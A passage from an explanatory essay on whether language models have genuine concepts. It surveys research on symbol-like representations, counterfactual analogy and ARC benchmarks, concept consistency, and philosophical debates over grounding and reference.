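The transformer's design mattered little. Li and Webb removed several features that seem suited to handling symbols, such as separate vectors for queries, keys and values, and flip rates stayed at about 90% or higher. They then trained a plain network without attention, which received all the words at once as one long list of numbers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to become accurate. It also reached 100% on a task with inputs like "Alice friendly Bob tall", where the researchers swapped binding identifiers instead of roles.

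This result is striking because the argument began with the claim that networks lack the right structure. But nobody yet knows how the plain network does it. The networks are small and were trained on one narrow task, and even the transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of their activity, and for one of the rules, later layers gradually moved the right word to where the network reads its answer. Li and Webb suspect that a network needs more varied rules to develop the other two groups of heads.

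### Symbols, an implementation of symbols, or a third thing?

Yang and colleagues call the roles symbols for two reasons. A role has the same representation whichever word fills it, and it points to a word stored elsewhere in the model, as a variable in a computer program points to a value. If that is right, these networks may succeed by implementing a classical system, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said in 1988 that a successful network would. Gary Marcus made the same argument against connectionists in the 1990s. Yang and colleagues accept part of it. They say their results count against the view that symbol processing has to be innate, but can also be seen as vindicating the view that human abilities require symbols of some kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, likewise describes the circuit as a learned form of variable binding and symbol manipulation.

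On this reading, connectionists have won the argument about whether networks can learn to be systematic, but by accepting their opponents' account of systematicity. Vegner and colleagues note that Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect systematic representations to underlie systematic behaviour. A network would count against that view only if it behaved systematically without such representations.

I think this gives Fodor and Pylyshyn too much credit for the explanation.

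Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds. Having symbols isn't enough to explain this, because a classical system can have unsystematic rules. Li and Webb's results suggest that this is partly because varied experience makes it hard to succeed without being systematic. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can reply that varied experience has this effect by producing symbols, so the explanation still needs them. Both points can be true, since the first is about why a network acquires a certain structure and the second is about what that structure does.

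Other researchers doubt that the structure is classical. In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model more likely implements the three stages approximately than exactly. The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads resemble each other when the roles match, but they also carry some information about the particular words. The later version leaves the question open and adds a further test. A classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB with one set of words was more than 98% accurate on entirely different words, so part of each output represents the role in the same way whatever the word. Because the classifier is a probe, it shows that this word-independent information is available, but it doesn't show that later layers use only that information.

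Binding identifiers also vary by degree. Feng and Steinhardt could blend two tags to make a new one that worked, but when they made two tags very similar, the model confused them. In a classical computer, two symbols are either the same or different, even though the voltages that carry them vary by degrees. The circuits treat every voltage within a certain range alike, so small differences have no effect on what happens next. Likewise, a network's roles would work as symbols if the leftover information about words never affected its answers. Researchers could test this by swapping only that information between two runs. If the answers sometimes changed, that might explain failures like those of Lake and Baroni's network, whose success depended on which colour a word stood for.

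Griffiths and colleagues try to settle the dispute by separating levels of explanation, following the vision scientist David Marr. At the computational level, we ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, we ask which representations and processes it uses to get there. They compare the first level to asking why birds can fly, which is a question about aerodynamics, and the second to asking how birds fly, which is a question about feathers and muscles. On their view, symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems that people and language models solve, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of how both approximate the solutions. They think today's networks probably fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them.

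This explains why a network without built-in symbols can behave as though it had them, since it learns from language, code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Li and Webb's networks learned from the same two rules whether or not each word kept to one role, yet the flip rate ranged from 98% to almost zero. The division into levels also doesn't answer the main question, because the circuit Yang and colleagues describe belongs to the algorithmic level. Taylor Webb is an author of all three papers, so this is more an open question among the same researchers than a dispute between rival groups.

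Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, argues that deep learning combines the two traditions by allowing both continuous and symbol-like representations. The network that Wu and colleagues trained fits this description well. It follows chains of letters by a general method, but it also uses a shortcut that works only for programs of about the right length. "Implementing a classical system" describes the general method much better than the shortcut, so no single label suits the whole network.

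The ABA and ABB results also have a simpler interpretation. The network may have a switch with two settings, one for copying the first word and one for copying the second. With only two rules, a representation of "the next word has role A" always occurs with a representation of "the rule is ABA", and the swaps change both together. A switch that works for any words would still be abstract, but the network couldn't combine it with other parts. To distinguish between these interpretations, researchers would have to test whether a role vector taken from one pattern has the same effect in a different one.

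Yang and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared tasks. They found the same three stages when models completed analogies between letter strings and between words, such as pairs of opposites. The heads that mattered for repeated words tended to matter for letter strings too. For opposites and synonyms, the overlap was low, and in some comparisons the correlation was negative. The models seem to use one general strategy but carry it out with partly different heads, which falls short of the single ability that Evans thought a thinker uses in every thought about the same thing.

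## Do networks grasp abstract ideas or only familiar forms of them?

A network could recombine its concepts freely and still have none that were very abstract. One abstract concept is that of the next item in an order. A language model's training text includes examples such as the alphabet, the days of the week and the whole numbers, but the model could handle all three by learning three separate lists. Researchers test whether it has the general concept by giving it an order it has never seen.

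### Letters in a new order

Douglas Hofstadter proposed letter-string puzzles in the 1980s as a simple way to study analogy. In a typical one, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one". The answer i j k e fits the rule "replace the last letter with e", but that rule treats e as special.

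In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students, and GPT-3 got more right on average. It could also apply a rule from letters to words. For example, if a b c changes to a b d, then "cold, cool, warm" should change to "cold, cool, hot". Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 had an abstract idea of succession.

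But GPT-3 had seen the alphabet in its usual order many times, so Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024). They followed *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), which had tested models on familiar tasks with altered rules. In one of their alphabets, b and u trade places, so b comes after t, and q r s t should change to q r s b. In other versions, they reordered up to 20 letters or used symbols instead of letters.

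People got 75% of all these puzzles right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the unfamiliar ones. In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's mistakes followed another rule that fitted the example, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models had trouble with counting, not analogy. To use a shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models were known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to find the positions and did about as well as people.

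Neither side's evidence is conclusive. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in a new alphabet, so it must have been able to follow the new order to some extent. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4 to give only its answer but let the version with code explain its steps first, so working in steps may have helped as much as the code did.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that people and models both did badly on more complicated letter strings. They also gave both groups grids of digits with one cell empty. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to the models, but moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner made them do much worse. People coped with both changes.

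Newer models do far better, though not all of them. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, tested five on the shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues had used. Half of the puzzles involved neighbouring letters and half involved letters two places apart:

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 99.2% | 97.3% |
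| **Kimi-K3** | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| **GLM-5.3** | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 did much better on the second kind than people, who got 51.5% right in an earlier experiment. The weaker models have odd gaps. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded only 3% of the time when the letters were two places apart and it had to replace one that broke the sequence. Someone with a general idea of order should be able to notice a letter that is out of order. GPT-5.4's score would be more convincing on a new shuffled alphabet, because Long and colleagues used only one, and some models may have trained on the puzzles, which have been online for years.

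A rule's direction also affects performance, even in the ordinary alphabet. Wessel gave a Gemma model two examples of a rule that replaces the first letter of a string with the one before it in the alphabet. The model always copied the unchanged last letter correctly but got the first letter right only 24% of the time. It did much better on a rule that moved forwards. People also find the alphabet harder to recite backwards, so this result doesn't show that the model lacks an idea of order.

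### Coloured grids

François Chollet introduced ARC, a visual test of abstraction, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. The second is identical, except that any black area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow. The shapes vary, and where the green outline has a gap, the area within it stays black. The solver needs the idea of being inside a shape, whatever the shape looks like.

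A solver might get through one puzzle by a trick, so in 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by 16 concepts, including inside and outside. A solver who has a concept should be able to solve most of the puzzles in its group.

ARC has had three versions. An early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the first in December 2024. The second has harder puzzles of the same kind. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest on the second version with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. The contest used hidden puzzles and the systems ran offline, so they couldn't look up the answers.

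*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading system. Several copies of a language model write programs that turn the first grid into the second and test them on the examples. A further step inspects and revises the results. A program that fills enclosed areas of any shape expresses the rule in a fully general form. But a system that tries many programs may also find one that fits the examples for the wrong reason.

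Trying combinations of built-in operations can solve some of these puzzles without any learned concepts. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a system with no neural network that searches for short programs that fit the examples, using ready-made pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, far short of the 2026 winners.

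A model can get the right answer by using the wrong rule. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule they had used for each ConceptARC puzzle. When the puzzles were given as text, the best models got about as many right as people did, but their rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. With pictures, the models got far fewer right, although they often stated the intended rule. Counting only correct answers therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated it for pictures.

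The third version, from March 2026, puts a system into a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at first, although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it got too long.

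Later models show the same effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. EconoTimes (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger agent system.

Much of the early failure on ARC-AGI-3 was probably due to models losing track of what they had already worked out, which can look like an inability to grasp a game's rules. But the high scores were achieved by models with memory and tools, so they are evidence of what the whole system can do, and only indirectly of what the network can do.

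### Defining a concept and using it

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether this holds for language models. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, they asked it to use the concept:

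| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Classify** | Is this poem a haiku? | About 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| **Generate** | Invent a game in which one player has a dominant strategy | 40% |
| **Edit** | Supply the missing part of a haiku | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

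Mancoridis and colleagues named this after Potemkin villages, fake settlements with nothing behind the façades. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, a correct definition is much weaker evidence that it understands the concept.

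A model might answer wrongly because it has a stable but mistaken idea of the concept, or because it has no stable idea of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted 32% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got half of the editing tasks wrong, so consistency doesn't guarantee that a model can use a concept.

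Some of the tasks were hard to mark, such as judging whether a Reddit post showed a certain bias, because people might well disagree about the answer. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with selected examples rather than people's scores. Their main point still holds. A language model has been trained on many definitions of a haiku, so giving one may be the easiest thing it can do with the concept. People often find defining a concept the hardest part. A child, for example, can tell dogs from cats long before being able to define either.

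In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran a larger test on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 491 concepts and 3,951 trials. They scored how well a model's judgments agreed with what it had produced, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged 0.89 when a model judged a single example it had produced, but 0.60 when it judged its own list of examples. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch and listed its attributes, then denied that the line had all of them.

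Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the models on medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, consistency on a concept didn't predict how often the model made mistakes with it. The researchers also acknowledge that some models may tend to answer yes, which would make them look consistent.

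A model that writes and judges haikus by the same standard comes closer to having the single ability Evans required than one that doesn't. But that standard may be wrong, like that of the person who counts five, eight and five syllables.

### Do models group things as people do?

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's concepts relate to one another. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and must supply the word. Llama 3 70B gave the exact word 79.5% of the time after seeing one example of the task, and 89.5% after seeing 24.

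Xu and colleagues then tried to mislead the model by pairing the description with a meaningless label. With no other examples, the model repeated the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word, so it wasn't just copying.

They also measured how similar the model's activity was for different concepts. For example, the pattern for "moon" might be closer to the one for "sun" than to the one for "spoon". These similarities changed little between prompts once the model had seen about 24 examples. The better a model did on the task, the more its similarities resembled those of other good models.

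The similarities also resembled people's judgements. Their correlation with people's ratings of word pairs was 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older way of representing words as vectors. When people picked the odd one out of three pictures, the similarities predicted their choice 52% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time.

A representation of the moon that keeps the same relations to other concepts across contexts is abstract in one important way. But prototypes also capture similarity between concepts, and they don't combine well. A model could place haikus correctly among other kinds of poem and still be unable to write one.

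Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested what models infer, which can't be determined from similarity alone. People who hear that all bears have a certain hormone readily conclude that a particular bear has it. They are less sure if they hear only that "bears" have it, and least sure if "some bears" do. Children make the same distinction from the age of four.

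Padmanabhan and colleagues first checked whether ten models that take both pictures and text could recognise the animals and understand "all" and "some". They continued with two that clearly passed, and both followed the human pattern. The models' internal representations of "every bear" and "all bears" were close despite the different wording. The two models seem to group statements by what follows from them.

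### Does new mathematics need new concepts?

A model can't have memorised the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres. These match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, as GeekRadar explains in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

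To get such a proof right, a model has to apply ideas like smoothness exactly, in cases that nobody has described. A model that knew only the familiar forms would probably go wrong. OpenAI's main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This is the strongest evidence so far that a network can use abstract ideas in unfamiliar cases, at least in mathematics.

It is less clear whether the work required new concepts. In the 1830s, Évariste Galois used groups of rearrangements of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved with roots, although the original question didn't mention such groups. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This suggests that AI isn't avoiding the need for new concepts mainly by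 searching for counterexamples.

That comparison is inconclusive because finding a counterexample may take a new idea, while a proof may only combine old ones. John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in 1956, in seven dimensions, so OpenAI's model didn't have to invent the concept, but it may have needed other new concepts to construct its examples.

Researchers who work with these results disagree about their value. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and clarified the work themselves.

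Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists are more critical. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They could hold this view even if AI's proofs were full of new ideas, because they are concerned with what mathematicians gain from the proofs.

A concept can also be both new and built from old ones. Textbooks now define a group as a set with an operation that meets a few conditions. Anyone with the concepts of a set and an operation can build the concept of a group from them, but very few of the concepts that can be built this way are worth having. Galois's achievement was to find one that was. If mathematicians start using a definition from an AI's proof to solve other problems, that will be good evidence that AI can find such concepts too. Most of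 these results are weeks or months old, so it is too early to tell.

### What does uneven performance imply?

Strong models still make mistakes on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

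Random slips could produce a drop of this size. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each try would be right five times in a row 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). If a model repeatedly failed on the same variant, a gap in its understanding would be more likely. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text.

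People also perform unevenly. They solved only about half of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles when the letters were two places apart, yet nobody concludes that they lack the idea of order. As the distinction between competence and performance suggests, a failure counts against having a concept only if nothing else explains it.

One way to find out is to remove the suspected obstacle. When OpenAI's model could keep its reasoning, it did much better at the games, so it must have been able to work out more of the rules than its first score suggested. Griffiths and colleagues ask for "species-fair" tests, which compare people and machines under fairly equal conditions. The original set-up was not species-fair, because people playing the games remember what they have already tried.

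A model that can tell what is inside a shape when the grid comes as text, but not when it comes as a picture, may have an abstract concept and poor vision. Or its concept may work only for text, in which case it isn't very abstract. The ConceptARC results favour the first explanation where models stated the right rule for a picture but drew the wrong grid, and the second where they couldn't state the rule at all.

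This unevenness is therefore a reason to judge a model's grasp of each concept separately, as we would a person's. GPT-5.4 probably has a general idea of order, though this still needs to be tested on an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4o could define the ABAB rhyme scheme and notice when a word didn't rhyme, but it couldn't reliably write a verse that followed the scheme, so at best it had part of the concept.

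## Are a network's concepts about anything?

A concept has to pick out a thing, a property or a relation. A network might recombine internal patterns that don't pick out anything, much as someone can finish a jigsaw puzzle face down by matching the shapes of the pieces, without learning what the picture shows. Even if a model defines and writes haikus well, it has no concept of a haiku unless something in its activity stands for haikus.

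For a network's concepts to be about anything, its own states have to be about something even when nobody is interpreting them. The fact that a model's sentences make sense to us doesn't settle whether this is so, because a sentence that the wind happened to trace in sand would also make sense to us.

### The room and the dictionary

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with rule books. Questions in Chinese come in, the person looks up which characters to send back, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The person understands neither the questions nor the answers, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

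The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and still not understand a word. The original reply still has some force for neural networks. A unit in a network only multiplies and adds, and nobody expects a single unit, or a single neuron, to understand Chinese. Someone who worked through a network's arithmetic by hand, or in their head, would be doing the units' job, so their ignorance of Chinese would leave open whether the network understood it.

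Others replied that the room needs cameras and arms to connect it to the world. Searle answered that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked about meaning rather than understanding. Suppose you try to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters you can't read, so you never learn what any of them mean. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He raised it only for symbolic systems and hoped that neural networks could solve it by linking symbols to what the senses detect.

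Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that networks trained on text seem to be stuck in the same circle, with vectors in place of symbols, but argue that some can escape it. They object that Harnad's solution links one representation to another, so it doesn't explain how the sensory representations come to be about anything.

### An octopus on the line

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a language model trained on text alone has no way to learn what expressions mean. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across. These intents concern things outside language, but text contains only the expressions.

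Bender and Koller imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. The octopus can manage small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without ever having seen a coconut. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

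Later models often give plausible answers to such requests, so the argument can't depend on the islander noticing the deception. It has to rest on the claim that even perfect answers would be meaningless if the octopus had no connection to coconuts or bears. Bender and Koller also limited their claim to training on form alone, and they accept that a system could learn some meaning from data that include further evidence of what people intend.

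Researchers have been about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some nontrivial sense. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) cites a 2022 survey of 480 people who work on language processing, in which 51% agreed that it could.

### Can a network borrow reference from us?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that we don't need much contact with a thing to talk about it. Suppose a student called Luke sends you the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." He has read only one line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it was false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have.

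Luke's only real belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so that belief can't connect him to Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, he is connected to Peano because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. This view, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed, is called externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms.

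The words in a model's training text have the same history as the line Luke read. If a model belongs to our linguistic community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that any model does.

The main difficulty is that to borrow a name's reference, a speaker must intend to use it as others do. Kripke wrote that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models can't have the intentions that meaning requires.

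In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". The object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must have determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector for both the animal and the equipment, so nothing in the model could determine which kind it means.

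That is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Millière and Buckner explain that later layers revise it according to context, so a model can have different patterns for the animal and the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also don't require the speaker to think about her intention, only that her concept of the animal explains why she says "bat". Researchers could test whether a model's pattern explains its words by changing the pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the pattern isn't a concept of an animal, but then their objection depends on what a model's internal states are about, which is the original problem.

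Other philosophers explain reference without appealing to intentions. Millière and Buckner report Koch's argument that a model's design can take the place of intentions, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of use in their training text. Pepp argues that even mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. New names are harder to explain. If a model makes a picture out of keyboard characters and names the picture's parts, those names have no earlier use to get their reference from.

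Even if a model's words can borrow their reference from earlier human uses, the model itself may still lack concepts. A photocopy of a book about Peano refers to Peano, but the photocopier has no concept of him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer and set aside whether the model does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that a history of use connects a model's words to earlier human uses but leaves something underdescribed.

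### Can meaning come from a web of concepts?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that reference is the key to meaning. We understand "perpetual motion machine" although there can't be one. We could also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for very big parcels. Stamps are alike in that people pay for them and attach them to things they want delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" does from its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

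A model could learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. On this view, the octopus may know a lot about coconuts without knowing what they look like. If they are right, a model that draws different conclusions from "all bears" and "some bears", as people do, already has part of the meaning of "all" and "some".

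Millière and Buckner list several difficulties with this theory. Ned Block, who developed it, was unsure whether a concept's role is its content or only helps determine it. His version also included links to the senses and to action in that role, and a model that only reads and writes text doesn't straightforwardly have such links. And if every relation between concepts contributes to their content, any change of belief alters every concept. Someone who learned that credit cards can pay for stamps would then no longer mean quite the same thing by "letter".

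The most serious difficulty is that the same set of relations can fit more than one subject. Hattiangadi and Schoubye illustrate this with an AND gate, an electronic circuit whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Nothing in the circuit determines whether it computes "and" or "or". If 1 stands for "true", it computes "and". If 0 stands for "true", it computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

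Directions have the same problem. If we swap north with south and east with west throughout a description, the relations between the directions stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 how a few direction words applied to a small text grid. The model could then apply related words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the grid. It seems to have learned how directions relate to one another, but it needed the examples to connect them to a particular grid.

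According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Ellie Pavlick argues that we should study a model's representations to find out whether they have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide. To do that, we need to know what would make an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that many theories of representation agree on. The information condition requires a state to carry reliable information about the thing it represents. The use condition requires the system to use that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire to a system that makes no use of that information.

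These conditions don't yet explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain usually responds to flies but sometimes to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never mistaken. We could explain away any error like this, by adding its cause to the list of things the state represents. Dora's thought that Carl is asleep would then be true whenever anything caused it, even if Carl was awake. For a concept to be about something in particular, there has to be a difference between what it applies to and what triggers it.

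The usual solution appeals to function. If evolution preserved the frog's state because it helped frogs catch flies, then the state's function is to detect flies, and responding to a bee is an error. Training can give a network's states functions in a similar way, because it strengthens whatever reduces the network's errors.

Millière and Buckner work through an example in which a model has to choose a singular or plural verb:

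1. **Decode the number.** If a probe can read from the model's activity whether the subject is singular or plural, the activity meets the information condition.
2. **Remove it.** If erasing this information stops the verbs agreeing with their subjects, the activity meets the use condition.
3. **Find an error.** Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". The researchers check whether the probe reads the subject as plural.
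4. **Correct it.** If it does, they change only that value to singular. If the model now writes "is", the wrong value caused the mistake.

Researchers have carried out the first two steps, but Millière and Buckner present the last two as a test for misrepresentation, not as a result. Repairing a mistake would be stronger evidence than causing one, because random damage would rarely fix a verb. If the probe read "singular" but the model wrote "are", the value would be right, and the mistake would probably come from how the model used it.

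We still need a reason to call the plural value an error rather than a correct representation of a nearby plural noun. Training provides one, because a model predicts verbs better by tracking the subject than by tracking nearby nouns. But grammatical number is a feature of language, and Bender and Koller's challenge concerns things outside language, such as coconuts and bears.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can carry information about the outside world because people see that world and write about it. The causal chain is long, but most people also know about uranium only from others. It is harder to show that the states have the function of carrying this information, since predicting the next word seems to give them only the function of tracking words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the later training in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness.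 This training favours states that help the model describe the world correctly, and when such a state leads to a false answer, it misrepresents the world.

A weakness of this argument is that people reward the answers they believe. If the people who rank answers share a misconception about elms, the training will favour it. The model's states might then have the function of tracking what people will accept about elms, which is the problem of the fly and the bee again. Training can avoid this problem when a computer checks the answers, as it can for programs and proofs, but a computer can't check claims about elms in the same way.

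In a closed domain, prediction alone may be enough to make a network's concepts about something. Millière and Buckner describe a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from its activity. When they changed the activity representing one square, the model's next move was legal for the altered position. Legal moves depend on the position, so training would favour states that track it. Later work suggests that the model uses many local rules, some conflicting, rather than one coherent picture of the board.

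Some critics think these conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a 2026 blog post in which Coelho Mollo and Millière looked back on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, wrote that engineers also tune simple controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that content requires a mind. A thermostat's state could then be about temperature without being a concept, since the thermostat can't recombine it with anything.

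A model's content might also be "alien". A state that people label "elm" might track some other feature that was useful in training and usually, but not always, occurs with elms. The state would still represent something, but it wouldn't be our concept of an elm.

### Does thought need the senses?

David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker" could think without ever having sensed anything. Mathematical thought is the most plausible case. Someone who thinks that seven is prime isn't thinking about how anything looks or sounds, even if they first learned to count with their fingers.

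Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a similar case. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages from his brainwaves. If he gradually learned to use it well and wrote "Get me out of here!", few people would call his words meaningless. But Izzy can see the screen, and he has a human brain, which evolved over millions of years in creatures with senses. His case makes it plausible that a thinker's words can be meaningful with very little sensory contact, but it doesn't show that they can be meaningful without any.

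Some concepts probably require sensation. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle, which people understand because they have felt one. A model could learn that tickling makes people laugh, and perhaps refer to tickles, without grasping what a tickle feels like.

Adding pictures to a model's training doesn't necessarily solve the grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. A network trained to predict these recordings would have far more information about the world than one trained on text, and its word for a football would be linked to the sight and feel of kicking one. But the data would still come from people's contact with the world rather than the network's own. Without the right history of selection, the network's states might represent only patterns in the recordings.

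Acting in the world can supply that history. A language model that only passes commands to a separately built robot doesn't acquire it. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such models with newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that are trained on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot succeed. If the robot misjudges where a cup is, it fails to pick the cup up, whatever anyone believes about the cup's location. Its states can therefore have the function of tracking the cup itself rather than people's beliefs about it.

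### Which theories allow a text-trained network to have contentful concepts?

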